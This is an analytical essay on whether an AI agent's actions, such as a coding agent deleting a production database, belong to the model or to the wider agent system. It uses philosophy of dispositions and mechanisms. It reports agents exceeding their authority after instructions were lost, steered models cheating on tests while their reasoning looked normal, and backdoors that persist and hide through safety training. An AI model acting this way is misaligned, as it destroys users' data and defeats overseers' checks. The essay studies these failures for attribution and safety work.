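# Did the Model Do It or Did the System? Attributing the Actions of AI Agents

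## The model, the agent system and the claim in dispute

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model picks the next step of a task, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the following step. Companies use agents to write code, search the web, answer customers and run servers. The language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, is the best-known part, and people often call the whole agent by the model's name. But the model cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, supplies the model's input text, runs the commands the model writes and keeps a record from one step to the next.

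This division makes it difficult to attribute an action, that is, to say who or what performed it or what explains it. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups, in nine seconds. Landymore's headline, *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, attributes the deletion to the model. The OECD's AI incident register entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes it to a coding agent that used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and ran through Cursor, a code editor. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the cloud provider Railway more than Cursor, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's interface allowed destructive commands without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as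 the data. Users on X replied that PocketOS might be just as much at fault for giving critical work to an agent.

These people could all agree on every event in the logs. They disagree about what to attribute the actions to, and partly about what that attribution should settle.

### One turn of the loop

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced; write θ for them. They stay fixed while the agent works. For any text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A separate routine, the sampler, picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. A whole reply a, made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ, therefore has the probability

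π_θ(a | c) = p_θ(a₁ | c) × p_θ(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × p_θ(aₙ | c, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where c, the context, is all the text in front of the network when the reply begins. The formula holds if the sampler follows the network's probabilities as they stand. Many products change them with a "temperature" setting, which at low values shifts the choice towards the likeliest tokens. Two products with identical weights can thus behave differently before any other software comes in.

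The context usually opens with a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions of whoever built or configured the product. The harness then adds the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier turns and perhaps notes from memory. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness reads the call, checks it against the agent's permissions and runs it, in some products only after a person approves it. The result may be a file listing, an error or a confirmation. The harness adds it to its record, may write a note to longer-term memory, and builds the next context. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call or when the run hits a limit on steps, time or money.

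In symbols, let s be the state, meaning everything the harness has on record at a given moment. One turn is then

s → c_H(s) → a ~ π_θ(· | c_H(s)) → s′

The harness H turns the state s into a context c_H(s). The model draws an action a from its distribution over possible replies (the dot stands for any of them). H executes a and updates the state to s′, which includes whatever the environment returned. The context carries the subscript H because two harnesses can build different contexts from the same state. This context is the model's only access to the past. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes a harness as what turns a "stateless text-completion engine" into an agent that keeps state. A single question to a chatbot is the limiting case, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats as an agent call with one model call and no external action.

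The vocabulary is new and unsettled. *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026, and a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives almost the same equation. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes that a harness needs four things while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Without the loop, the system is just a text generator that answers once. Macedo also quotes Anthropic's documentation for its coding product: "Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it."

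Other writers define these terms differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that adds tools, memory and services. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "scaffold" for all the code and prompts around the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts temperature, sampling strategy and even the choice of model as parts of the harness. In software testing, as Macedo notes, a harness runs a program through tests and scores it.

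"Harness" here covers both halves of Reid and colleagues' division. "Agent system" means the model, harness, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and safeguards running together. It also includes sampler settings, such as temperature, which are not part of the weights. That last choice matters little in itself, but it has to be stated because an experiment that "changed only the harness" may also have changed the temperature.

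### A deleted database

In an invented case, a developer asks a coding agent to clean up a firm's customer tables, and says at the start that it must work on the test copy and never touch production. The agent does so for three hours. When the transcript nears the maximum length the model can take in, the harness compacts it, replacing the older turns with a short summary. The summary gives the goal, the tables already done and the tables still to do, but omits the prohibition on touching production. The next context holds this summary, a configuration file with the production password and a new message from the developer, "carry on". The model's reply contains a command that drops the production database. The agent has permission to run such commands, and the harness runs it.

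Let D be the set of replies that would delete that database. The probability π_θ(D | c_H(s)) was close to zero in the morning but not in the afternoon. The weights θ were the same both times, so the change came from the context. But the context could not delete the database by itself, and another model given the same summary might have asked the developer a question instead.

Something close to this happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until told. According to Yue's account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction." The agent kept deleting emails while Yue typed orders to stop.

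In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that incident as an experiment. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message that told it to continue but gave no permission to delete, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30 sessions, but also in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

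Wang and colleagues' before-and-after comparison changes more than the rule, because the later sessions also contain the prompt to continue and a shorter text. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates these changes. It compares a full context, a compacted context that keeps the user's restrictions and a compacted context that omits them, across five models and four kinds of task. In that test, agents exceeded their authority 0% of the time when the restrictions were present, whether or not the context was compacted, and the rate rose only when the summary omitted the restrictions.

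*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints and finds that compaction kept around 81% of them. Instructions about how to work and what to avoid disappeared about six times more often than specifications of what to build. A ban on touching production belongs to the first group. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a subtler effect. A summary is a new text in a new voice, and it can change what seems settled and how much caution seems due. An agent has little reason to look for lost content without some sign of what is missing. Some harnesses insert a notice that compaction has taken place.

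The model's weights also affect whether an agent breaks a rule that its summary has dropped. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models nine tasks, each with a rule early in the session and a later request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in full view. After compaction, under settings that Chen made deliberately aggressive, models broke the rules 30% of the time overall. The increase varied by rule, from 67 percentage points for a requirement to write emails in English to 14 points for a ban on dropping a production database and zero for a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen argues that training has already made models reluctant to do dangerous things, so their refusals partly survive the loss of the instruction. The deletion in the invented example is therefore less likely than the missing line alone would suggest, because it requires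 a model that training has not made cautious enough to refuse without the rule.

In many products the harness only starts the compaction, and a language model writes the summary, often the same model that does the work. So a language model, rather than the harness, may have lost the rule. Chen tested every pairing of three models in the roles of summariser and worker, with 15 runs for each pairing and using only the organisation-specific rules.

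| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of runs in which the agent broke the rule. Chen concludes that violations depend on which model writes the summary, not on which model acts. The summary writer's influence is well supported, since GLM's summaries kept the rate low for every acting model. But ruling out the acting model's influence is too strong. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate was 93% with one acting model and 33% with another, a large gap even for such small samples. So in the invented case, "the model" may have contributed to the deletion twice, by writing a poor summary and by writing the command, while the harness determined which text it received each time.

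### Five subjects and three claims

English accepts several subjects for "deleted the database":

- the model, meaning the trained network, whose weights many other customers are using at the same moment without incident;
- the instance, meaning this one run with its own context and history, which had the rule in the morning and lacked it in the afternoon;
- the agent system, in which the same model sat behind these particular tools, permissions and compaction settings;
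- a group of agents, if the first agent had passed the clean-up to a second, or if the run that wrote the summary counts as a different agent from the run that wrote the command;
- the deployer, meaning the firm that put the agent to work and let it reach the production password (the companies that built the model and the harness are candidates of the same kind).

Choosing among them is harder than it looks because people can use the sentence to make three different claims: who performed the act, what explains it, or who must answer for it by apologising, paying or changing how things are done. In ordinary life people easily keep these apart. Suppose a nurse injects the wrong drug because a pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. The label explains the error and the hospital may owe the patient compensation, but no one concludes from the hospital's debt that the nurse didn't give the injection.

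"The model deleted the database", read as a claim about what performed the deletion, rests on the fact that the network produced the destructive command. But the same command would have deleted nothing if it had been printed in a chat window with no tools attached. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) emphasizes this second fact and holds that agency is "not located in the model alone". Which fact should count for more depends on what performing an action requires, and evidence about compaction cannot settle that.

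As a claim about explanation, the sentence depends on which cases are being compared. If we ask why this run ended in a deletion when the same agent had behaved well that morning, the answer is the missing rule, because that is what changed. If we ask instead why this agent dropped the database when another, given the identical summary, stopped to ask, the answer is the weights, provided nothing else differed. Both answers can be true of the same deletion. Philosophers call factors like these difference-makers, because changing one while holding the rest fixed changes the outcome.

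Who is answerable for the act depends on a third set of facts, such as who knew that summaries lose instructions, who could have withheld the password, and who had promised what to whom. A log of the run may contain none of these facts. Crane's complaint about Railway is mostly of this third kind, and partly of the second, since a confirmation step might have prevented the loss. The complaint is compatible with a headline that attributes the deletion to Claude.

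Mistakes arise when someone establishes one claim and then assumes another. Someone may say "the model did it" to report where the command came from, then advise buying a different model, though a different model with the same summary and password might do the same. Or someone may find that a compaction setting explains the loss and conclude that the harness's vendor must pay, though the deployer may have chosen the setting.

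### Two senses of "level"

People often frame the disagreement as whether the fault lies "at the model level" or "at the system level", but "level" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Levels of composition relate parts to the wholes they make up. Artificial neurons make up a network, the network is one part of an agent system, and several agent systems may make up a group. *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, a textbook, describes the same nesting in biology, where the parts of a mechanism (an organised set of working parts) are one level below it and are often mechanisms themselves. Things at different levels of composition are distinct, as shown by the fact that one can swap the model and keep the harness.

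The other sense comes from David Marr, who studied vision. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four "nearly independent levels of description", which Marr's 1982 book reduced to three. The computational level is what task a system performs and why. The algorithmic level is how the system performs it, meaning the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. An adding machine's task is to add, its algorithm may use binary or decimal digits, and its parts may be gears or transistors. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) stresses that these are levels of analysis, not of organisation, and that each contributes something the others leave out. On their reading, the computational level also takes in the system's environment,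 because the reason for performing one task rather than another lies there.

Marr's three levels are three descriptions of one thing. *Size levels*, an essay on the philosophy of levels, points out that this makes it awkward to say the algorithm causes the computation, since the algorithm, in its context, is how the computation gets done. For the same reason, it would be odd to ask whether the addition or the gears produced the total. Asking whether the model or the agent system deleted the database is not odd in that way, because the agent system contains much besides the model, and those other parts could have been different.

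Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to the kind of network that agents use. At the computational level, they reason that because a model is trained to predict the next token, it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fit this prediction when asked to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. At the algorithmic level, they infer representations and processes from patterns of error and judgments of similarity. At the implementation level, they examine artificial neurons and circuits, so for a language model "physical" includes parts of a program.

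But the scheme can apply to more than the network. The agent system in the invented case also has its own task, procedure and realisation.

| | Task | Procedure | Realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Predict the next token, as later training has reshaped that aim | Learned steps that turn a context into probabilities | Weights, artificial neurons and the chips that run them |
| Agent system | Clean up the customer tables without touching production | Build a context, sample a reply, run the tool call, compact when the transcript is long | The model, the harness's code, servers, files and passwords |

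Each row describes one subject in different ways, and the subject changes from row to row. The dispute over who deleted the database is mainly about the rows. It gets muddled when a speaker changes the subject and the description together, as in "the model only turned a context into probabilities; it was the system that tried to finish the job". That sentence describes the model by its procedure and the system by the task a user gave it, so the contrast owes as much to the change of description as to the change of subject. One could equally say that the model produced a plan for finishing the job and that the system only passed strings between programs.

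## The view that the model acts

Read literally, "the model deleted the database" means that the trained network performed the deletion. The best argument for this reading is that an act belongs to whatever selected it, and the network selected this one. Before the reply, the agent could still have listed the tables, asked the developer a question or dropped the production database, and the harness would have carried out any of these actions in the same way. The distribution π_θ(· | c), which the network computed from its context, made one of them likelier than the rest.

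Experiments on the inside of models also locate the selection in the model. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues on agents that must pick a tool from a menu. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its output, and calculated the average difference between the activations for one tool and those for another. When they added that difference while the model ran, changing nothing outside the network, the model usually switched tools and then wrote its request in the format the new tool required. These were single choices from a menu, much simpler than three hours of database work.

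Training shapes how a model selects its replies. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes how developers first train a network to predict mostly human-written text and then train it further to respond as an assistant with a certain character. Both stages adjust the weights θ, making some replies more likely in some contexts. If a coding agent tends to delete things before asking, that tendency may well come from training, even though no one wrote it into the harness.

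Such habits can also carry over from one product to another. A firm that moves the same weights into a different coding product will give the model different contexts and may see different behaviour, but the function that turns contexts into probabilities stays the same. *EigenBench* (2025) roughly measures what persists when the instructions change. It gave five models five personas each, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and scored the values that the 25 combinations displayed. The model explained 21% of the variance in the scores and the persona 79%. Those shares depend on how different the chosen personas were, and the test did not cover long tasks with tools. Still, the model's 21% is hard to explain if models have no tendencies of their own.

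### Dispositions and masks

Philosophers call tendencies of this kind dispositions. A disposition concerns what a thing would do in certain circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise, so a glass that never breaks can still be fragile. The simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, is that a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

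Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird found a problem with this analysis in the 1990s. A fragile glass packed in foam would not break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as before, because the foam only interrupts the process by which the blow would break it. Johnston called such a factor a masker.

A harness that blocks deletion looks a lot like foam. Let D again be the set of replies that would delete the database if the harness ran them, and let r_H be the share of such replies that the harness does run. For a single turn,

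P(deletion) = π_θ(D | c) × r_H

A block sets r_H to zero and does not change π_θ(D | c). The agent system no longer deletes anything, but the model is as likely to issue the command as before, so a firm that moves the model to a harness without the block may lose its data.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen would resist this description. They hold that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, a model behind a block is not disposed to delete. David Lewis's view that dispositions are intrinsic, and so shared by exact duplicates, counts against this. An exact duplicate of a glass is usually imaginary, but models are routinely duplicated, and a company may run thousands of copies of the same weights in different products. Choi and Gundersen's view would imply that two identical files have different dispositions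 because of the software around them.

In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn offers a way to keep what is right in both positions. A wrapped glass is still disposed to break, but the wrapping masks that disposition. The glass and its wrapping together are a different object, which lacks the disposition. So "this model tends to delete databases" and "this agent system does not" can both be true.

For Turyn, something also masks a disposition if it only makes the object show the disposition less often, or to a lesser degree, than it otherwise would. Turyn's example is bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 50% to 20%. A confirmation prompt that a tired developer usually approves is a partial mask of this kind, with r_H below one but well above zero.

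Philosophers who write about dispositions also warn against inferring a tendency from a single act. In an example of Lewis's, someone who hates styrofoam tears up a styrofoam dish on hearing the sound it makes when struck. The dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck because this person would tear it up. A bug in a harness could similarly make a model appear to have a tendency it lacks. If the harness misread a harmless request to clean a table and ran a destructive script, the database would disappear even though the model had no tendency to delete it.

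### Telling a masked tendency from an absent one

Turyn calls this the possession problem. A rubber ball and a glass both survive a fall in bubble wrap, and the difference between them appears only when they fall without it. The test therefore needs two sets of cases with the same stimulus and conditions, one with the mask and one without.

To measure how often a model would try to delete a database if nothing stopped it, evaluators can give the agent a decoy database, let the delete command appear to succeed, and count how often the model issues it. Counting blocked attempts in the ordinary product may not be enough, because a block often changes what the model reads as well as what the harness runs. For instance, the tool descriptions may leave out deletion, or an earlier attempt may have returned "permission denied". The test has to remove those signs too, or the block will still influence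 the model's behavior.

The number of runs also matters. Turyn says that testing a coin takes fewer throws than testing one side of a thousand-sided die. If a model deletes nothing in 100 independent runs, its true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a deletion.

Deciding which contexts to test is harder. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would show it in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. If we apply this to models, the strength of the tendency to delete is the average of π_θ(D | c) over some set C of contexts, which is close to what evaluators measure as a propensity. But the set of possible contexts has no natural boundary or weighting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for Manley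 and Wasserman's proposal. In ordinary speech, people avoid the problem by leaving the conditions unstated. As Turyn notes, an interior designer can truly say that a television is disposed to break when dropped while a construction worker truly denies it, because one has a household in mind and the other a building site. A claim about a model's tendencies can likewise be assessed only relative to a set C.

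Chen's compaction experiment is a test of this kind because it compares the same models with a rule in view and after compaction. If violations rose once the rule was gone, the written rule had been masking a tendency. Violations of the ban on disclosing a social security number, for example, did not rise, so either the models had no tendency to disclose it or something other than the rule was preventing them.

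That other factor might be in the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to O'Brien, who led the study *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the unsafe knowledge remains in the weights. People who can download a model can remove the refusals with a little further training. O'Brien's team instead filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining text, to keep models from learning it, and then tried to train the knowledge back in. The University of Oxford (2025) reports that the model trained on the filtered text withstood 10,000 steps and more than 300 million tokens of such training.

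Retraining can test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. But it also changes the weights, so if a behaviour appears after enough retraining, the researchers may have either uncovered it or taught it. One way to tell is to compare how much retraining was needed with how much it takes to teach the behaviour to a model that never had it. A tendency that returns after a few steps of unrelated training was probably already present before that training.

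Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird deny that it can when the interfering factor is intrinsic to the agent and relatively permanent. Turyn is more permissive and mentions drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with a person's capacities. Refusal training fits Handfield and Bird's description when a company keeps the model's weights private, but fits it badly when anyone can download them and train the refusals away. Whether a model "really" has a tendency to do what it was trained to refuse may therefore depend on who can alter the model.

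Some tendencies show only under a particular trigger. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model's outputs under the conditions sampled could come from more than one set of dispositions. It cites 2024 experiments with backdoors, behaviours that researchers train a model to show only in response to a chosen signal. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind of training could teach the model to hide the behaviour. Tests that didn't include the signal would not reveal the backdoor, however many were run.

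### Safety as a property of the model

If tendencies belong to the model, some safety work should be done on the model. Cullen O'Keefe takes this position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a May 2024 response to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. Choosing well takes skill, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

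Strictly, this is a claim about where to intervene. Better brake pads make a car safer, but that doesn't make safety a property of brake pads. The theory of dispositions adds what is missing, since a change to the weights goes wherever the weights go. A filter in the harness protects only the products that use it, and an attacker who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights also protects against that attacker, though perhaps not if the attacker's harness can look the knowledge up.

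*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions that divide along similar lines. Upstream safety is the study of a general-purpose model apart from any particular use, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or could itself evade human control. Downstream safety, the older engineering tradition, is the study of a product in its context. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

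Upstream assessment resembles car engineers' practice of analysing a component as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric motor. A car may have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and the analyst must cover every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so assessing it upstream raises the problem of choosing C again, now with practical consequences.

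Their summary of how developers argue for a model's safety also matches the distinction between absent and masked. In an "inability" argument, developers claim that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. In a "control" argument, they claim that existing measures would prevent such an outcome, which means the measures mask whatever the model might do. In a "trustworthiness" argument, they accept that the model could cause such an outcome but deny that it has a tendency to do so.

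### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, also takes the model as its unit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks, which must meet four conditions:

- model-level, in that they explain why the network gives the output distribution it does, apart from the software that uses it;
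- ontic, in that they refer to real entities and not to convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, in that they trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable, in that evidence could show them to be wrong.

Researchers have good practical reasons to start with the network. They know every weight, can repeat a computation exactly, and can alter any intermediate value to see what follows. Training also leaves structure in the network that lets it handle new cases, and researchers want to explain this structure. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the focus on models historically contingent, and think a similar science of whole systems is possible. The field's focus on models is therefore weak evidence that the model is what acts.

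Its experiments are better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt that emotion, averaged the model's activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. This gave them a vector for each concept, such as "desperate" or "calm". They could then steer the model by adding a vector to its activations as it ran.

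In one check, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. Steering it towards "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's preference score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Steering it towards "hostile" lowered the score by an average of 303. The researchers also gave the model programming tasks where it could cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The Decoder reports that steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common and steering towards "calm" made it rarer. In some of the "desperate" runs, the written reasoning stayed methodical, so a reader of the transcript would have seen no sign of the steering.

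Here the task and the harness stayed the same while the model's internal state varied, and the agent's conduct varied with it, so the internal state affected the conduct. This does not show that the same state causes cheating in ordinary use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that effective steering vectors in two other models were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change in activation, and that steering at the natural size did little. Steering that strong can change an output without recreating the state the model normally uses. This objection is somewhat weaker against Sofroniew and colleagues, because the emotion vectors that best tracked the model's preferences without steering also tended to shift those preferences most when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85). However, that result concerns stated preferences, not cheating.

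### From a cause to a motive

A complete account of why the network produced the command would explain only part of the deletion, which also needed a password, a permission and a program to run the command. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede this when they write that although models may think, "only systems behave".

A defender of the model view can answer that human acts also depend on others. Someone who posts a threatening letter has threatened the recipient, although the postal service carried it. This reply works well for a harness that only runs what it receives, but less well for one that dropped the user's prohibition from the model's context an hour earlier, since a postal service doesn't normally change what the writer knows.

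People often go further and say that the model knew it was doing wrong and wanted to succeed anyway. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay prompted by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, examines what would justify such a claim. Some of those agents had written that an action was probably out of scope and then taken it. The essay describes an experiment with a very small network trained to add three-digit numbers. The digits of the answer could be read perfectly from the network's activations, yet some plausible accounts of how it used that information failed on new data. Finding the information in the activations was therefore not enough to show how the network used it.

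Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this difference into their account of representation, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. On their account, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and an intervention on the pattern can make the model mistake one case for another. If "the model knew the action was unauthorised" is to explain what the model did, a pattern in its activations should meet all three conditions.

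Recent experiments suggest that agents often fail the condition about use. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) steered two small models along the direction in their activations that encodes calling a tool, and could flip their decisions to call one. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) instead intervened on an agent's correct belief, which did not change the action in either direction. If that result holds more widely, "it knew, and did it anyway" may accurately describe an agent whose knowledge played no part in producing the act.

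The failure can also lie in the researchers' tools. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of the model's activations during reasoning predicted fairly well how strongly the model favoured a single action. But steering along a direction associated with an action produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. A null result like this might mean that the model does not use the representation, or that it does but the intervention was too crude to show it.

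The word "wanted" is easier to defend if wanting is a disposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a view it calls narrow dispositionalism, on which desiring something means having suitable dispositions to behave and to form other mental states, and does not require conscious experience. On this view, an agent might count as wanting to complete its tasks if it pursued task completion across many settings, found new methods when old ones were blocked and gave up other things for it. A single transcript shows far less than that. Even *Propensity Inference* (2026), which studied how features of the environment affect models' behaviour, describes its method as behaviourist and says it did not produce an explicit model of the language models' beliefs or aims.

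The arithmetic essay proposes a more demanding test for the claim about knowledge. Researchers would look for an internal representation of the limit on what the agent may do, then check whether the representation's strength predicts when agents stop and whether it persists across changes of wording, task and model. They would then alter the representation and see whether the agent became more or less likely to exceed the limit.

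## The view that the whole system acts

Some writers argue that the whole system acts, because a network that only computes probabilities cannot delete anything. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, calls a language model "a brain without hands" and writes that "the model can be swapped out, the agent persists". On this view, the agent is the external system that runs the model's tool calls, together with its control logic, tools, memory and policies, and the model is a component it uses.

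The swap doesn't show whether the model or the agent acts, because the weights also stay the same when they move to a new harness. An agent that keeps its tools and policies may also behave very differently with a new model, as Chen's compaction experiment showed. A better argument that the system acts needs to explain how parts together produce something that none of them produces alone, and philosophers of biology have developed such an explanation.

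### How parts produce a phenomenon

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is a signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse to the second cell and bind to its receptors, and the binding changes the second cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Explaining the signal means describing how each stage produces the next, without gaps.

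The invented database deletion has the same form. It starts with a nearly full transcript, a password in a configuration file and permission to run destructive commands. The harness prompts a model for a summary, the model writes one that omits the ban, and the harness builds a context from that summary. The model then computes a distribution, the sampler picks a command, the tool runner executes it and the server drops the database. The sentence "The model deleted the database" names one entity in this series and leaves out most of the activities.

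Machamer and colleagues also hold that an object is a cause only in a derivative sense. Strictly speaking, the activity of penicillin cures pneumonia, rather than the drug itself. By the same reasoning, weights stored on a disk do nothing, and a claim that the model did something should be a claim about what the network computed in that run.

The word "regular" in their definition fits accidents poorly, because an accident may happen only once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers now use a minimal definition that drops regularity and requires only that parts act and interact in an organised way. Organisation separates a mechanism from an aggregate such as a heap of sand, whose weight is the sum of the weights of its grains. An agent is organised in this sense, because the same parts would produce different behaviour if its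 permission check ran after each command instead of before it.

Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. The opening of a sodium channel is part of the mechanism that changes a nerve cell's voltage, which is part of the mechanism by which nerve cells signal. Researchers in each field stop breaking a mechanism down when they reach parts they find unproblematic for their purposes, which Machamer and colleagues call "bottoming out". An engineer debugging an agent may treat the call to the model as a single step, while an interpretability researcher would study what happens inside it. So the mechanistic account doesn't refute the model view, because the network is itself a mechanism for producing replies, within a larger mechanism that deletes databases.

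### Changing the part and changing the whole

Not everything inside a system belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour. A mouse's stomach is inside the mouse while it swims through a maze, but it doesn't help the mouse find its way. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for telling working parts from bystanders, known as mutual manipulability. Write S for the whole, ψ for its behaviour, X for a part and φ for what the part does. In the version that Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, uses, X's φ-ing is a component of S's ψ-ing if and only if

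- (i) X's φ-ing is a part of S's ψ-ing;
- (ii) some intervention on X's φ-ing would change S's ψ-ing;
- (iii) some intervention on S's ψ-ing would change X's φ-ing.

For an agent system that is cleaning up customer tables, conditions (ii) and (iii) come out as follows.

| Part and activity | Effect of changing the part | Effect of changing the whole's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes a distribution over replies | With other weights, the agent may ask the developer instead of dropping the database | On another task, the network computes other distributions |
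| The context builder assembles and shortens the text | If the summary keeps the ban, the agent is less likely to delete | On a longer job, there is more to compact |
| The tool runner executes commands | If it refuses the command, the database survives | If the agent only drafts a report, the runner executes other commands |
| The memory stores notes between steps | Without a list of finished tables, the agent may repeat work | If the agent works in another order, the memory holds other notes |

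All four pass, so the mechanism of the deletion includes more than the model. Experiments support the entries for the model and the context builder. Chen varied the acting model, and *The Missing Boundary* compared summaries with and without the user's restrictions.

The permission to run destructive commands is harder to classify. Revoking it would have saved the database, but nothing the agent did that afternoon changed the permission. The same is true of the password, and of the weights if we consider them as stored numbers. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver's 2007 wording, which counts a part as relevant if it passes in both directions and as irrelevant if it fails in both. Permissions and passwords pass in only one direction, so this wording doesn't classify them as either.

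Baumgartner and Casini also describe a logical objection to condition (iii). Craver required that an intervention on the whole affect the part only through the whole. But nobody can change what a whole does without changing what some of its parts do. For example, a person gives the agent a new task by changing the text in its context.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, responded with a new test, "matched interlevel experiments", which treats the behaviour as a path from an input to an output. Researchers start the task while blocking the part and check that the output changes. They stimulate the part and check that the output appears. They also start the task normally and check that the part becomes active. The part's activity when researchers manipulate it must be of the same kind as in the normal run, and within an overlapping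 range.

This matching requirement is useful for experiments on agents. Steering vectors dozens of times larger than the natural changes in a model's activations would fail it. Chen's deliberately aggressive compaction might also fail it if no real harness compacts that aggressively.

A part can be relevant even if it fails the new test. One kidney can regulate the blood's concentration alone, so removing the other may change nothing. Likewise, if the harness and the database server both ask for confirmation, disabling one check may not change the outcome. Baumgartner and Casini argue that passing can mislead too. They construct a system in which each of the three experiments succeeds under a different background condition, but the input does not affect the output through the part under any single condition. For agents, this means all three experiments should use the same temperature, tools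 and permissions.

### Where the agent ends

Mutual manipulability works less well for the agent's surroundings. The contents of the database affect what the agent does next, and the agent's commands change them. The developer reads the agent's progress and types "carry on", so the developer and the agent also affect each other. If conditions (ii) and (iii) were enough, the developer would be a component of the agent, along with every website the agent can edit. The system would have no natural boundary and could include much of the internet.

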